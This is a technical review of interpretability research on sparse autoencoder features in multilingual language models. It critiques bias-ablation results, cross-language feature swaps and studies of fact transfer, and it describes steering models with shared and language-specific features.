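Many ablations increased bias. On disability stereotypes, removing Llama-Scope features raised the bias score by 0.280 on average, while removing Gemma-Scope features lowered it by 0.090 and the two multilingual suites showed almost no average change. A feature that is more active on "grandfather" than on "grandson" may support the stereotype or counteract it. Its layer doesn't help predict whether removing it will raise or lower bias, since depth explained less than 0.2% of the variation in the signed effects.

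The effect of ablation may also depend on how the features are chosen. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), which also ablates bias-related SAE features, found that features chosen by attribution and features chosen by correlation affected bias differently across demographic groups. Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose theirs by activation alone, so they may have missed features that affect the output more strongly.

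In Llama-Scope, removing the language-agnostic features had a larger effect, reducing measured bias by 46% to 79%, depending on the language, compared with 32% to 55% for language-dependent features. The language-agnostic features had no such advantage in Llama-Multi or Qwen-Multi. In Gemma-Scope, the language-dependent features had larger effects in English and Spanish.

The evidence that ablating a single feature had any effect is weak outside Llama-Scope. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested each feature on each type of bias and reported the share of tests that showed a nominally significant reduction. If no feature had any effect, 2.5% of two-sided tests at the usual 5% level would still show one. The shares were 9.6% in Llama-Scope, 4.3% in Qwen-Multi, 3.1% in Gemma-Scope and 1.8% in Llama-Multi.

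They also report that about 18% to 20% of the pairs of a feature and a bias type in most suites had medium or large effects. Effect size here is Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by its standard deviation, so a very small change can have a large $d$ if it is consistent from sentence to sentence. In Llama-Multi, 6.8% of the pairs had a large $d$, even though no ablation in that suite lowered the bias score by more than 0.052.

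### How many stable effects chance would produce

Random error can make a feature look language-agnostic. Suppose removing a feature does nothing, and the measured changes in English, Spanish and Dutch are independent random errors of similar size. The LSS is below 0.5 whenever the average of the three changes, ignoring its sign, is more than twice their standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, this happens about 11% of the time, or 7% if the standard deviation uses a divisor of two instead of three.

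Only Llama-Scope's share of language-agnostic features, 18%, is clearly higher than chance. The other three suites had shares of 6% or 7%, no more than chance would produce. Some of the language-agnostic features in those suites may still have real, stable effects, because features whose real effects differ between languages would push the share below the chance level.

Two points together also make the absence of category-agnostic features unsurprising, which makes the contrast with languages less striking. First, an effect is less likely to be even across many contexts than across a few. With the same random errors and six categories instead of three languages, fewer than 1% of features would pass the threshold. Second, Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected each feature for its response to one category, so we'd expect a feature about body weight to affect stereotypes about weight more than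 stereotypes about age. Neither point explains why Llama-Scope had 98 language-agnostic features.

Random error also helps to explain why stable features had larger effects in Llama-Scope. Two features could each have the same true effect in every language, −0.10 for one and −0.01 for the other. If measurement error adds a standard deviation of 0.02, the stronger feature's score will typically be around 0.2, so it will usually count as language-agnostic. The weaker feature will usually count as language-dependent, because the error is twice the size of its effect. The language-agnostic group then has larger effects only because its members' effects are large enough to measure reliably.

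We would expect the same advantage in the other suites if their features also had a mix of strong and weak effects. But if most of their labels come from random error, the labels don't separate strong features from weak ones, and we should expect no advantage. Reporting each feature's LSS with a confidence interval would help to distinguish these cases, as would assigning the labels on half of the stereotypes and measuring the effects on the other half.

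### Differences between autoencoder suites

The suites differ most obviously in how many features are active at once. A residual-stream vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and Llama-Multi rewrites it as a sum of about 10,827 features on average. That is a third of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the representation is hardly sparse. It is also more features than the vector has dimensions, so many different combinations could produce the same vector, and each feature contributes very little.

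A rough calculation shows how much this dilution could matter. If a vector is the sum of $n$ equally long contributions in unrelated directions, each is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the total. One contribution is therefore about 14% as long as the vector when 50 features are active and about 1% when 10,827 are, a 15-fold difference. The largest reduction in bias was 19 times smaller in Llama-Multi than in Llama-Scope. The two ratios needn't agree, because real contributions differ in length and aren't unrelated, but dilution could plausibly account for much of the difference in bias reduction. A null result from a single ablation in Llama-Multi or Qwen-Multi is therefore weak evidence that the concept behind the feature is unimportant.

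Allowing fewer active features can make an autoencoder's features less accurate. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data in which two true features were active on average. When the autoencoder could use fewer than two, it mixed correlated features together, and below 1.7 the learned features barely resembled the true ones. Nobody knows the right number for Llama-3.1-8B. If 50 is too few, some Llama-Scope features may combine several related concepts. Removing one would then remove more than one concept, and the effects in this suite would be too large instead of too small.

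The language of the training text is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two Llama suites, although the evidence comes from a different task. Al Ghussin and colleagues trained English-only and multilingual autoencoders with the same design and amount of text, and used them to push Llama's translations into a chosen language. At layer 15, the output was in the chosen language 61% of the time with the English-only autoencoders, 57% with the multilingual ones and 0.1% with Llama-Scope. Since the English-only and multilingual autoencoders performed similarly, something other than training language must explain most of Llama-Scope's failure.

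They also found that Llama-Scope's features distinguish languages poorly, less well than the original residual stream does. This could be one reason it has more language-agnostic features than the other suites. If an autoencoder represents a concept with the same feature in English, Spanish and Dutch, removing that feature will tend to have similar effects in all three. Another autoencoder trained on the same model might use partly separate features for each language, so the share of language-agnostic features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

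The suites also differ in their base models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training text. Tumurchuluun and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences in results to any one property, and they describe their effect sizes as only partially replicated.

### The missing reconstruction error

The ablation formula in the stereotype study leaves out the autoencoder's error term, so the comparison is fair only if the baseline run also passes through the autoencoder. The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline run does this. If the baseline is the unmodified model, every measured effect combines the effect of removing the feature with the effect of the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

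This could produce a spurious link between stability and effect size. Suppose passing activations through one autoencoder changes the bias score by −0.10 in English, −0.12 in Spanish and −0.08 in Dutch. The measured effect of every feature in that autoencoder includes these changes. A feature that contributes nothing would therefore have an LSS of 0.16 and count as language-agnostic, with an apparent effect of −0.10.

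The evidence on whether the stereotype study adds the reconstruction error back is mixed. Al Ghussin and colleagues do add it back in their steering experiments, and Al Ghussin is also a lead author of the stereotype study, so its code may do the same even though its formula doesn't. But reductions of 46% to 79% are surprisingly large for removing one feature from a dictionary of 32,768. The average rise of 0.280 on disability stereotypes is also surprising, because it comes from many different features that all have effects in the same direction. A reconstruction effect shared by every ablation would explain both results. Ablating a feature that is never active on the test sentences would settle the question, because any change in bias would have to come from the reconstruction.

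### What the bias score measures

A change in the bias score doesn't always mean a change in the stereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, tested scores that compare the same statement about two groups, including on stereotypes from SHADES. They give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using the average log-probability of the words that follow the group's name:

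| Statement | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

By the usual score, the model associates girls with being both good and bad at mathematics, because both statements are more probable after "Girls". Stepanova and colleagues found contradictions of this kind for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes across the models and languages they tested. They propose subtracting one difference from the other, which here gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, a slight association between boys and being good at mathematics.

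An ablation could change the usual score without changing this association. Suppose removing a feature lowers the log-probability of each statement after "Girls" by 0.2. The usual score moves from −0.33 to −0.13 for "good at math" and from −0.48 to −0.28 for "bad at math", so the difference between them is still 0.15. Removing the feature has changed how the model continues a sentence about girls, but not what it associates with them. Tumurchuluun and colleagues would count this as an effect on bias, and would call the feature language-agnostic if the effect occurred in all three languages.

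The choice of wording adds more error. Stepanova and colleagues rewrote each stereotype in several ways, split the versions into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength in each half. Even with their improved scores, the rank correlation between the halves averaged only around 0.7 in English and between 0.60 and 0.66 in Spanish. A feature's effect could therefore appear to differ between the two languages when it is actually the same, especially if the dataset has only one wording for each stereotype.

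### Redundancy and the choice of languages

Tumurchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations don't account for redundancy, so other features or self-repair may hide part of a feature's effect. To test for this, one could remove the language-agnostic features together and compare the result with removing an equally active group of language-dependent features.

They also note that all three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and that they didn't examine stereotypes about combinations such as older women. The choice of languages limits the meaning of "language-agnostic" more directly. English, Spanish and Dutch are all European languages with plenty of training text, and English and Dutch are closely related. SHADES doesn't include Turkish, the only one of the four original languages outside the Indo-European family. A feature could therefore count as language-agnostic in this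 study and still have no effect in Turkish, even though the data used to find it included Turkish questions.

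## Swapping the values of shared features between languages

Swapping a feature's values between languages can test whether a feature that is active in both English and French has the same function in both. Ablation shows only what a model loses without the feature. In a swap test, a researcher has the model solve a problem in each language, copies the feature's value from the French run into the English run, and checks whether the output changes. If the two values are interchangeable, the model should continue the English solution as before. Bogdanov and Huang ran this test on five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3-mini.

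Bogdanov and Huang used 250 school-level mathematics problems from MGSM, a multilingual collection. Each model attempted every problem separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. They kept only the problems that the model got right in all six languages, which left between 60 problems for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen. They then fed the written solutions back through the model and recorded the residual stream at the layers where CKA between languages was highest, 78 layers in all.

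### Two autoencoders for each layer

At each of these layers, they trained two sparse autoencoders. The plain one learned only to reproduce the activations. The other, which they call a geometry-invariant SAE, also learned to give similar features to activations from the same problem. For an activation $i$, the extra term in its loss is roughly

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

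where $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two sets of feature activations, divided by 0.1. Suppose a batch contains one other activation from the same problem and two from different problems. If the similarities are 0.9 for the match and 0.5 for the others, the loss is 0.04. If all three are 0.5, it is 1.10. Training therefore pulls activations from the same problem together and pushes different problems apart.

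A match can come from any language and any position in the solution, so the first word of the English solution and the last word of the Chinese one count as a pair. This probably favours features that stay active throughout a problem, such as one for its subject matter, as well as features for particular steps of reasoning.

### The swap, step by step

Bogdanov and Huang lined up solutions by counting tokens back from the end, because the same step can come at different distances from the start in different languages. To swap from French into English, they took the vectors at matching positions and encoded both with the autoencoder. They then found the features active in both, gave those features their French values in the English vector, and left all other features alone. Finally, they decoded the result, added back the English vector's reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers.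 The whole edit comes down to

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in S}\left(f_i^{\text{French}} - f_i^{\text{English}}\right)v_i$$

where $S$ is the set of shared active features. For example, if features 3, 8 and 12 have values of 4, 2 and 1 in English, and features 3, 8 and 20 have values of 5, 2.5 and 3 in French, only features 3 and 8 change. Feature 12 keeps its English value, and feature 20 stays at zero.

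They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the swap, always at the last token of the reasoning. To compare layers with different amounts of sharing, they divided by the number of features swapped:

$$\text{KL per shared feature} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}_{\text{cross}}}$$

The bars are averages over problems, language pairs and positions. If swaps between languages produce an average divergence of 0.4 and involve 50 features, the score is 0.008. A lower score is supposed to mean the features are more interchangeable.

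Subtracting $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{same}}$ is meant to correct for disruption that has nothing to do with language. But the same-language donor is the same solution replayed, so the swap replaces every value with itself and the correction is zero. A more informative control would swap values between two different English solutions to the same problem. If that produced a divergence of 0.38, most of the 0.4 between French and English would come from differences in wording or reasoning. Bogdanov and Huang sampled only one solution per problem and language, which they list as a limitation.

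### Results by model

The number of features two languages shared differed greatly between models. The table gives the range of this number across layers, as a proportion of the 128 features that can be active at once. The last column gives the number of layers where the aligned autoencoder had a lower KL per shared feature than the plain one.

| Model | Sharing, plain | Sharing, aligned | Aligned did better |
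|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 layers |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

In both Qwen models, sharing generally rose with depth. Llama's stayed low at every layer, and Gemma's stayed high.

The aligned autoencoder raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer in every model. In Gemma, CKA rose by 0.25 to 0.41, yet swapping became more disruptive at all 16 layers. The largest rise, 0.67, was in Llama, where the aligned autoencoder did worse on most layers. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that researchers shouldn't use geometric similarity as a proxy for interchangeability. The models were the same in both conditions, so the higher CKA means only that a different autoencoder represented the same activations more uniformly.

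### Results by level of sharing

Bogdanov and Huang also grouped the 78 layers by how much sharing the plain autoencoder found.

| Sharing found by plain SAE | Autoencoder | Features swapped | Total KL | KL per shared feature | Top prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Plain | 15 | 0.20 | 0.0124 | 15% |
| Below 15% | Aligned | 31 | 0.30 | 0.0114 | 15% |
| 15–60% | Plain | 53 | 0.43 | 0.0080 | 28% |
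| 15–60% | Aligned | 77 | 0.25 | 0.0033 | 18% |
| Above 60% | Plain | 114 | 1.58 | 0.0138 | 33% |
| Above 60% | Aligned | 114 | 3.52 | 0.0303 | 47% |

With the plain autoencoder, total disruption was greatest where languages shared the most features, but those swaps also changed the most features. Disruption per feature was lowest in the middle group, so it neither rose nor fell steadily with sharing.

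The aligned autoencoder did better on 49% of the layers with low sharing, 83% of those in the middle and 6% of those with high sharing. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the level of sharing is a useful guide to whether alignment will help. However, dividing their layer-by-layer results by model as well as by sharing points to a different explanation:

| Sharing found by plain SAE | Qwen (both) | Llama | Phi | Gemma |
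|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 4 of 4 | 7 of 17 | 7 of 16 | none |
| 15–60% | 20 of 20 | none | 0 of 4 | none |
| Above 60% | 1 of 1 | none | none | 0 of 16 |

The aligned autoencoder did better on every Qwen layer, whatever the level of sharing. The middle group's success rate is high because 20 of its 24 layers are from Qwen, and the high-sharing group's is low because 16 of its 17 are from Gemma. The level of sharing may still matter, but these data can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

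### Dividing by the number of features

Some of the successes also depend on dividing the total divergence by the number of shared features. If an aligned autoencoder doubles the number of shared features and raises the total divergence by half, its score improves even though the swap does more damage. Multiplying each layer's score by its number of shared features gives the total, which rose on 6 of the 25 Qwen layers where the aligned autoencoder scored better. In Llama's five deepest layers, which all count as successes, the total rose on three and was about the same on two. Most of the Qwen improvements therefore remain without the division, but those in Llama's five deepest layers come from dividing by a larger number.

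KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in logits, so KL per shared feature depends on which features are swapped together and does not measure the effect of a typical one. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and swapping one feature changes the difference between their logits by 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.00125. If ten such features all push in the same direction, the difference changes by 1 and the divergence is 0.12. That is 0.012 per feature, nearly ten times as high, although each feature changes the logits by the same amount as before. If five of the ten push the other way, the changes cancel and the divergence is zero.

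### What a low divergence can mean

Swapping a feature's values between two languages may leave the output unchanged either because the model uses the feature in the same way in both languages or because it barely uses the feature. Suppose feature A has a value of 5.0 in English and 5.1 in French, and each unit moves the logit of the next token by 1. Feature B has values of 5 and 1, and each unit moves the logit by 0.01. Swapping A changes the logit by 0.1, and swapping B changes it by 0.04, so B looks more interchangeable. But zero ablation in English would change the logit by 5 for A and only 0.05 for B.

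Bogdanov and Huang didn't ablate the shared features, so the study doesn't measure how much the model depends on them. Ablating the same features at the same position would provide a baseline for judging the effect of the swap. A divergence of 0.4 after a swap would be good evidence of interchangeability if ablation produced a divergence of 8, but no evidence if ablation also produced 0.4.

The aligned autoencoder could also lower the divergence by describing less of the activation. Its reconstruction error was typically 1.5 to 2 times that of the plain one, and the swap doesn't change this error. The more of the English vector is in the error term, the more of it remains after the swap. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two largest relative improvements were at layers 16 and 19, where the score fell by over 90%. The aligned autoencoder's reconstruction error at those layers was 3.2 and 4.2 times that of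 the plain one. Bogdanov and Huang say that these spikes in error don't affect the later evaluation because most of the features are still active on some inputs, but this doesn't rule out that the larger error lowered the score.

### The donor controls

Two control experiments provide some evidence about whether the model uses the shared features. At seven representative layers, Bogdanov and Huang either took values from a different problem in the same language pair or shuffled the right problem's values among the shared features. If the model doesn't use these features, neither change should make the swap more disruptive.

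Values from a different problem were more disruptive in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffled values in 13 of 14. The size of the difference varied greatly:

| Layer, plain autoencoder | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29 | 0.0088 | 0.0114 | 0.0127 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 17 | 0.0144 | 0.0206 | 0.0164 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 | 0.0088 | 0.0081 | 0.0645 |
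| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 0.0061 | 0.0019 | 0.0063 |

In Gemma, shuffling the values was about seven times as disruptive as swapping them between languages. The model must therefore be sensitive to these features, and values from another language are much better substitutes than random ones. This is fairly good evidence that the values are interchangeable between languages, and it comes from the model in which the aligned autoencoder never did better. But values from a different problem worked just as well, so the shared features at this layer seem to carry little information about the particular problem.

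In Phi's layer 3, shuffled values were hardly worse than the right ones, which gives little evidence that the model distinguishes between them. Across all 14 comparisons, values from a different problem were typically only about a quarter more disruptive than values from the right problem. Much of what makes the features interchangeable is probably common to solving mathematics problems in general.

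The features support this interpretation. Bogdanov and Huang examined nine of the most consistently shared features, and six fire on the punctuation that ends an answer, such as the full stop after "should be 29". Another fires on the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish. But they ranked features by activity on the last token before the answer, which favours features of this kind, so languages may still share features in the middle of the reasoning.

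### How the activations were scaled

The autoencoders were trained on normalized activations, in which each coordinate had its mean subtracted and was divided by its standard deviation, but in the main experiment Bogdanov and Huang encoded activations that hadn't been normalized. If a coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, values of 95 and 105 become −1 and +1 after normalization but look nearly identical without it. The same features may then be active on almost every input. This could explain part of Gemma's 87–96% sharing. Bogdanov and Huang say sharing is about as high between different problems.

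They repeated the swaps at six layers with scaled activations. The conclusion held at both Qwen layers but reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The scores also changed a lot. For the plain autoencoder at layer 24 of Qwen3-1.7B, KL per shared feature rose from 0.008 to 0.074. The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma, so the finding that its features are so widely shared has not been confirmed with properly scaled inputs.

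### What the experiment leaves out

Keeping only problems that a model solved in all six languages makes the solutions comparable, but it also removes cases in which the model might rely on different features in one language and fail. This filter removed 190 of Llama's 250 problems, so its 4–6% sharing applies only to the problems it solved in all six languages. Sharing on the other problems could be higher or lower.

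The score covers only one prediction, the token that follows the reasoning. By then, the solution has often stated the answer, so the next token may be a line break or the start of the formatted answer. A swap could change the formatting without changing the answer, or damage an earlier step without affecting the next token. When the top prediction changed, Bogdanov and Huang didn't run the model further to check whether it still gave the right number.

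The position of the swap can also affect the divergence. Some swaps were as far as 500 tokens before the end, where they could affect the last prediction only through attention. A low divergence there may mean only that the edit was far away. But two solutions of different lengths may be at different steps 300 tokens from the end, which would make the features look less interchangeable than they are.

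A low score can mean that the swapped values are interchangeable or that they are irrelevant to the output. An experiment can distinguish these cases by requiring the output to change. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) takes the model's activation for one concept, such as a mill, and averages it over several pairs of languages. The researchers then insert the average while the model translates a different word, such as "skirt", into French. The model should write the French for "mill" if the concept is shared and the model uses it, but it will still write the French for "skirt" if it ignores the inserted activation. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applied activation patching to translation in Llama 2 7B and reported that the model has concept representations independent of language. Both studies patch whole activations, so they can show that languages share a usable representation of a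 concept, but not how much any one SAE feature contributes.

### Facts that transfer between languages

Sharing features may determine whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another, even if the effects of single shared features are small or hard to measure. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch, most with about 2 million parameters. They generated thousands of facts about when and where invented people were born and died, and wrote sentence templates to express them. They split the templates into two artificial languages that shared no words except the names, cities and years. During training, some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one.

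The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language in which they had learned them. When asked in the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. To explain the difference, Blum and colleagues compared the residual-stream vectors just before the model gives the city or year:

$$\text{Unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the vectors for the same fact in the two languages, and sim is the average cosine similarity. If sentences expressing a fact in one language have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.45 to those in the other language, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the language makes little difference.

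Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred facts well developed unified representations early in training, while those that transferred poorly went through a phase in which they grouped sentences by language more than by meaning.

Blum and colleagues then changed the training data to find out why the model represents the languages separately. One cause is that the language of a text helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. They added facts to make every city and year equally common in both languages, and transfer improved even though the number of facts appearing in both did not increase. Adding the same facts in a way that increased the imbalance made transfer worse.

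The other cause is that the languages are easy to tell apart. To test this, Blum and colleagues trained models that read text one character at a time. Transfer was better when both languages used lowercase letters than when one used lowercase and the other capitals.

These experiments show that the data affect both unification and transfer. They don't directly show that unification causes transfer, because Blum and colleagues never altered a trained model's representations. A causal link is still the most natural explanation, since a model that stores a fact in a form only one language uses has no obvious way to use that fact in the other.

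Real languages differ in grammar as well as vocabulary, and often spell names differently. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian, and changed the training data to separate facts that transferred from English from those the model learned in Persian or guessed from superficial clues. Only a small fraction of the facts learned in English transferred. Persian and English use different scripts, so the result fits the idea that languages share less when they are easy to tell apart.

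Separation between languages early in training needn't be permanent, though. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank followed three multilingual models through pre-training and found that representations specific to each language gradually converged.

Blum and colleagues found a close link between similarity and transfer, while Bogdanov and Huang found that greater similarity often didn't make features more interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Blum and colleagues compared models that had learned different representations, whereas Bogdanov and Huang compared two autoencoders' descriptions of the same model.

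Neither result shows how much a single shared feature affects the output. One model might store a fact once, in a form that both English and Spanish use, while another stores it separately for each language. Removing what English uses would destroy the English answer in both models, but only the first would also lose the Spanish answer. Only the first could have learned the fact in English and recalled it in Spanish. Unification also concerns whole vectors, and removing any one feature from a shared representation may have little effect.

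## Steering with shared features

Swapping a shared feature's values between languages keeps them close to values that occur in ordinary text. Steering often moves a feature further from its ordinary values, and the effects depend on whether the feature mainly responds to the input or mainly makes particular words more likely in the output.

### Detecting a word and producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) define a score for each role. Both scores use the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits directly to the feature's direction. These are the tokens the feature would promote most if no later layer changed its contribution.

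The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens and $\ell$ is the list, the score is

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature that fires most strongly on "primary" and also has "primary" on its list will have a high input score.

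The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest, and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If steering makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.81, the output score is about 0.81.

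Two features of Gemma 2 show the difference between input and output scores. A feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect related to the word. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has forms of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

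Steering with the "primary" feature changed the output despite the feature's low output score. The score measures only how much steering promotes the words on the feature's list, so a feature with a low score can still change the output in other ways.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, and most scored near zero on at least one of the two. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in roughly the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A few features scored high on both, but steering with these often produced words that go with the concept. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

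### What selection by output score gains

Many features chosen by what activates them steer poorly. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature to generate 50 short texts, then counted how many words from that feature's list appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 words per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Layer depth doesn't explain all of the gain, because selecting by output score within later layers also raised the average, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

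This test partly repeats the selection, since the output score and the word count use the same list. The AxBench benchmark provides a better test. It scores steered text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a very low score on any one lowers it sharply. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

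| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench published it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the published scores. Compared with their own run without selection, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Selection also drops the concepts whose features have low output scores, so the higher averages cover an easier set of concepts. Output scores are still useful for choosing features, but asking the model for the concept works about twice as well.

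*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. One explanation is that an autoencoder can split a concept over several similar features, so a ranking may include one of them and miss others that work just as well.

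### One dictionary for four models

A feature can also be shared between models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns feature strengths back into activations. Each feature therefore has a different direction in each model, but training encourages it to fire on the same text in all four.

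The features mostly fire on the same text. For each of 90 features, Ognev and colleagues wrote a description from each of the four models' strongest examples, without seeing the descriptions for the other models. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the features.

To test whether the features also have the same effect across models, they took 280 candidates, most of them chosen because the models used them widely and in similar ways. In each model, they added four times the feature's typical strong activation to the residual stream and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for lists from different features. An overlap of 0.19 is about six to ten matching tokens out of 30, depending on how overlap is computed.

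The true agreement is probably higher, because the test counts only identical strings. A feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but the Chinese equivalents in Qwen, so the test counted these as mismatches. Other disagreements were real, and features for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

Ognev and colleagues also scored 100 features in each model and correlated the scores between models. The correlation was about 0.92 for how well a description matches a feature's activations, but only 0.37 to 0.46 for whether intervening on the feature produces the described behaviour, depending on how they wrote the descriptions. Noise could explain part of this difference, since intervention scores were low in every model. In a separate test using Arad and colleagues' two scores, the correlations were 0.52 for input scores and 0.48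 for output scores. Across the four models, features are therefore more consistent in when they fire than in what they do, perhaps because the training objective rewards only matching activations.

### Topics that steer and detectors that don't

Ognev and colleagues then steered the four models with 12 of the shared features. They set the dose as a multiple of each feature's natural strength, which they defined as the median of its 20 highest activations in the model being steered. At each dose, the models continued 16 prompts for 60 tokens, and a panel of language models judged whether the feature's concept was present and rated coherence from 1 to 5. The judges weren't told which texts came from steered models.

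| Dose | Rise in the share of texts with the concept | Coherence, steered | Coherence, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × natural strength | 16–22 points | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 × | 30–42 points | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 × | about 50 points | collapsed | 3.8–4.3 |

The coherence ratings exclude Gemma, whose texts scored 1.0 to 1.8 even without steering. The unsteered ratings differ between rows because the researchers discouraged repetition only at the lowest doses. As a control, they added random features scaled to the same length. These changed the share of texts with the concept by at most 4 points at any dose, so the effect comes from the feature's direction, not just from the size of the disturbance.

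The effects of individual features varied widely around the averages. At twice their natural strength, features for geological layers and for text in capital letters steered all four models. Features for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition steered three of the four. Features for month names, large quantifiers and the years in citations did not produce their concept in any model at any strength tested.

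All 12 features came from the same dictionary and the same depth in each model, and the dose followed the same rule. The month and geology features were both shared between the models, but steering with the month feature never worked, while steering with the geology feature always did. This is good evidence that being shared isn't enough to make a feature useful for steering, though 12 features are too few to estimate how common either outcome is.

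Ognev and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between input and output features. A feature that fires on "March" may help the model predict what comes after a month, such as a date. Steering with it could then make the model write numbers, much as the "primary" feature produced "school". The judges would still record a failure because no month appears. The month feature may affect the output in all four models without producing the concept in its description.

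### Changing the output language

Some of the most dramatic steering results come from features that are specific to one language. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the language in which Gemma-2-9B continues an English prompt by altering a single feature at one layer. To find candidates, they ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and calculated each feature's average difference in activation between the languages. They kept the three features with the largest differences at each layer and added the difference to the feature while the model wrote:

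$$z'_j = z_j + \Delta_j$$

If a feature averages 0 on English and 30 on French, steering adds 30. The edit is therefore about as large as the model's own change between the two languages, so the researchers don't need to search for a steering strength.

They tested each feature on 500 prompts and used an automatic classifier to identify the output language.

| Target language | Steering, best feature | Instruction in the prompt |
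|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

The steering figures are for the best of the three candidates at each layer, so a typical language feature would steer less well. The instruction was a single generic sentence given to a different, instruction-tuned version of the model. Better wording might narrow the gap. Even so, a feature that is almost inactive in English can change nearly every word the model writes after an English prompt.

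The steered texts stayed roughly on topic. Chou and colleagues measured how similar each text was in meaning to its prompt, using a multilingual model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The scores ranged from 0.395 for French to 0.509 for Chinese. Two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt scored 0.456 against each other, but this is only a rough guide because it compares two continuations rather than a continuation with its prompt.

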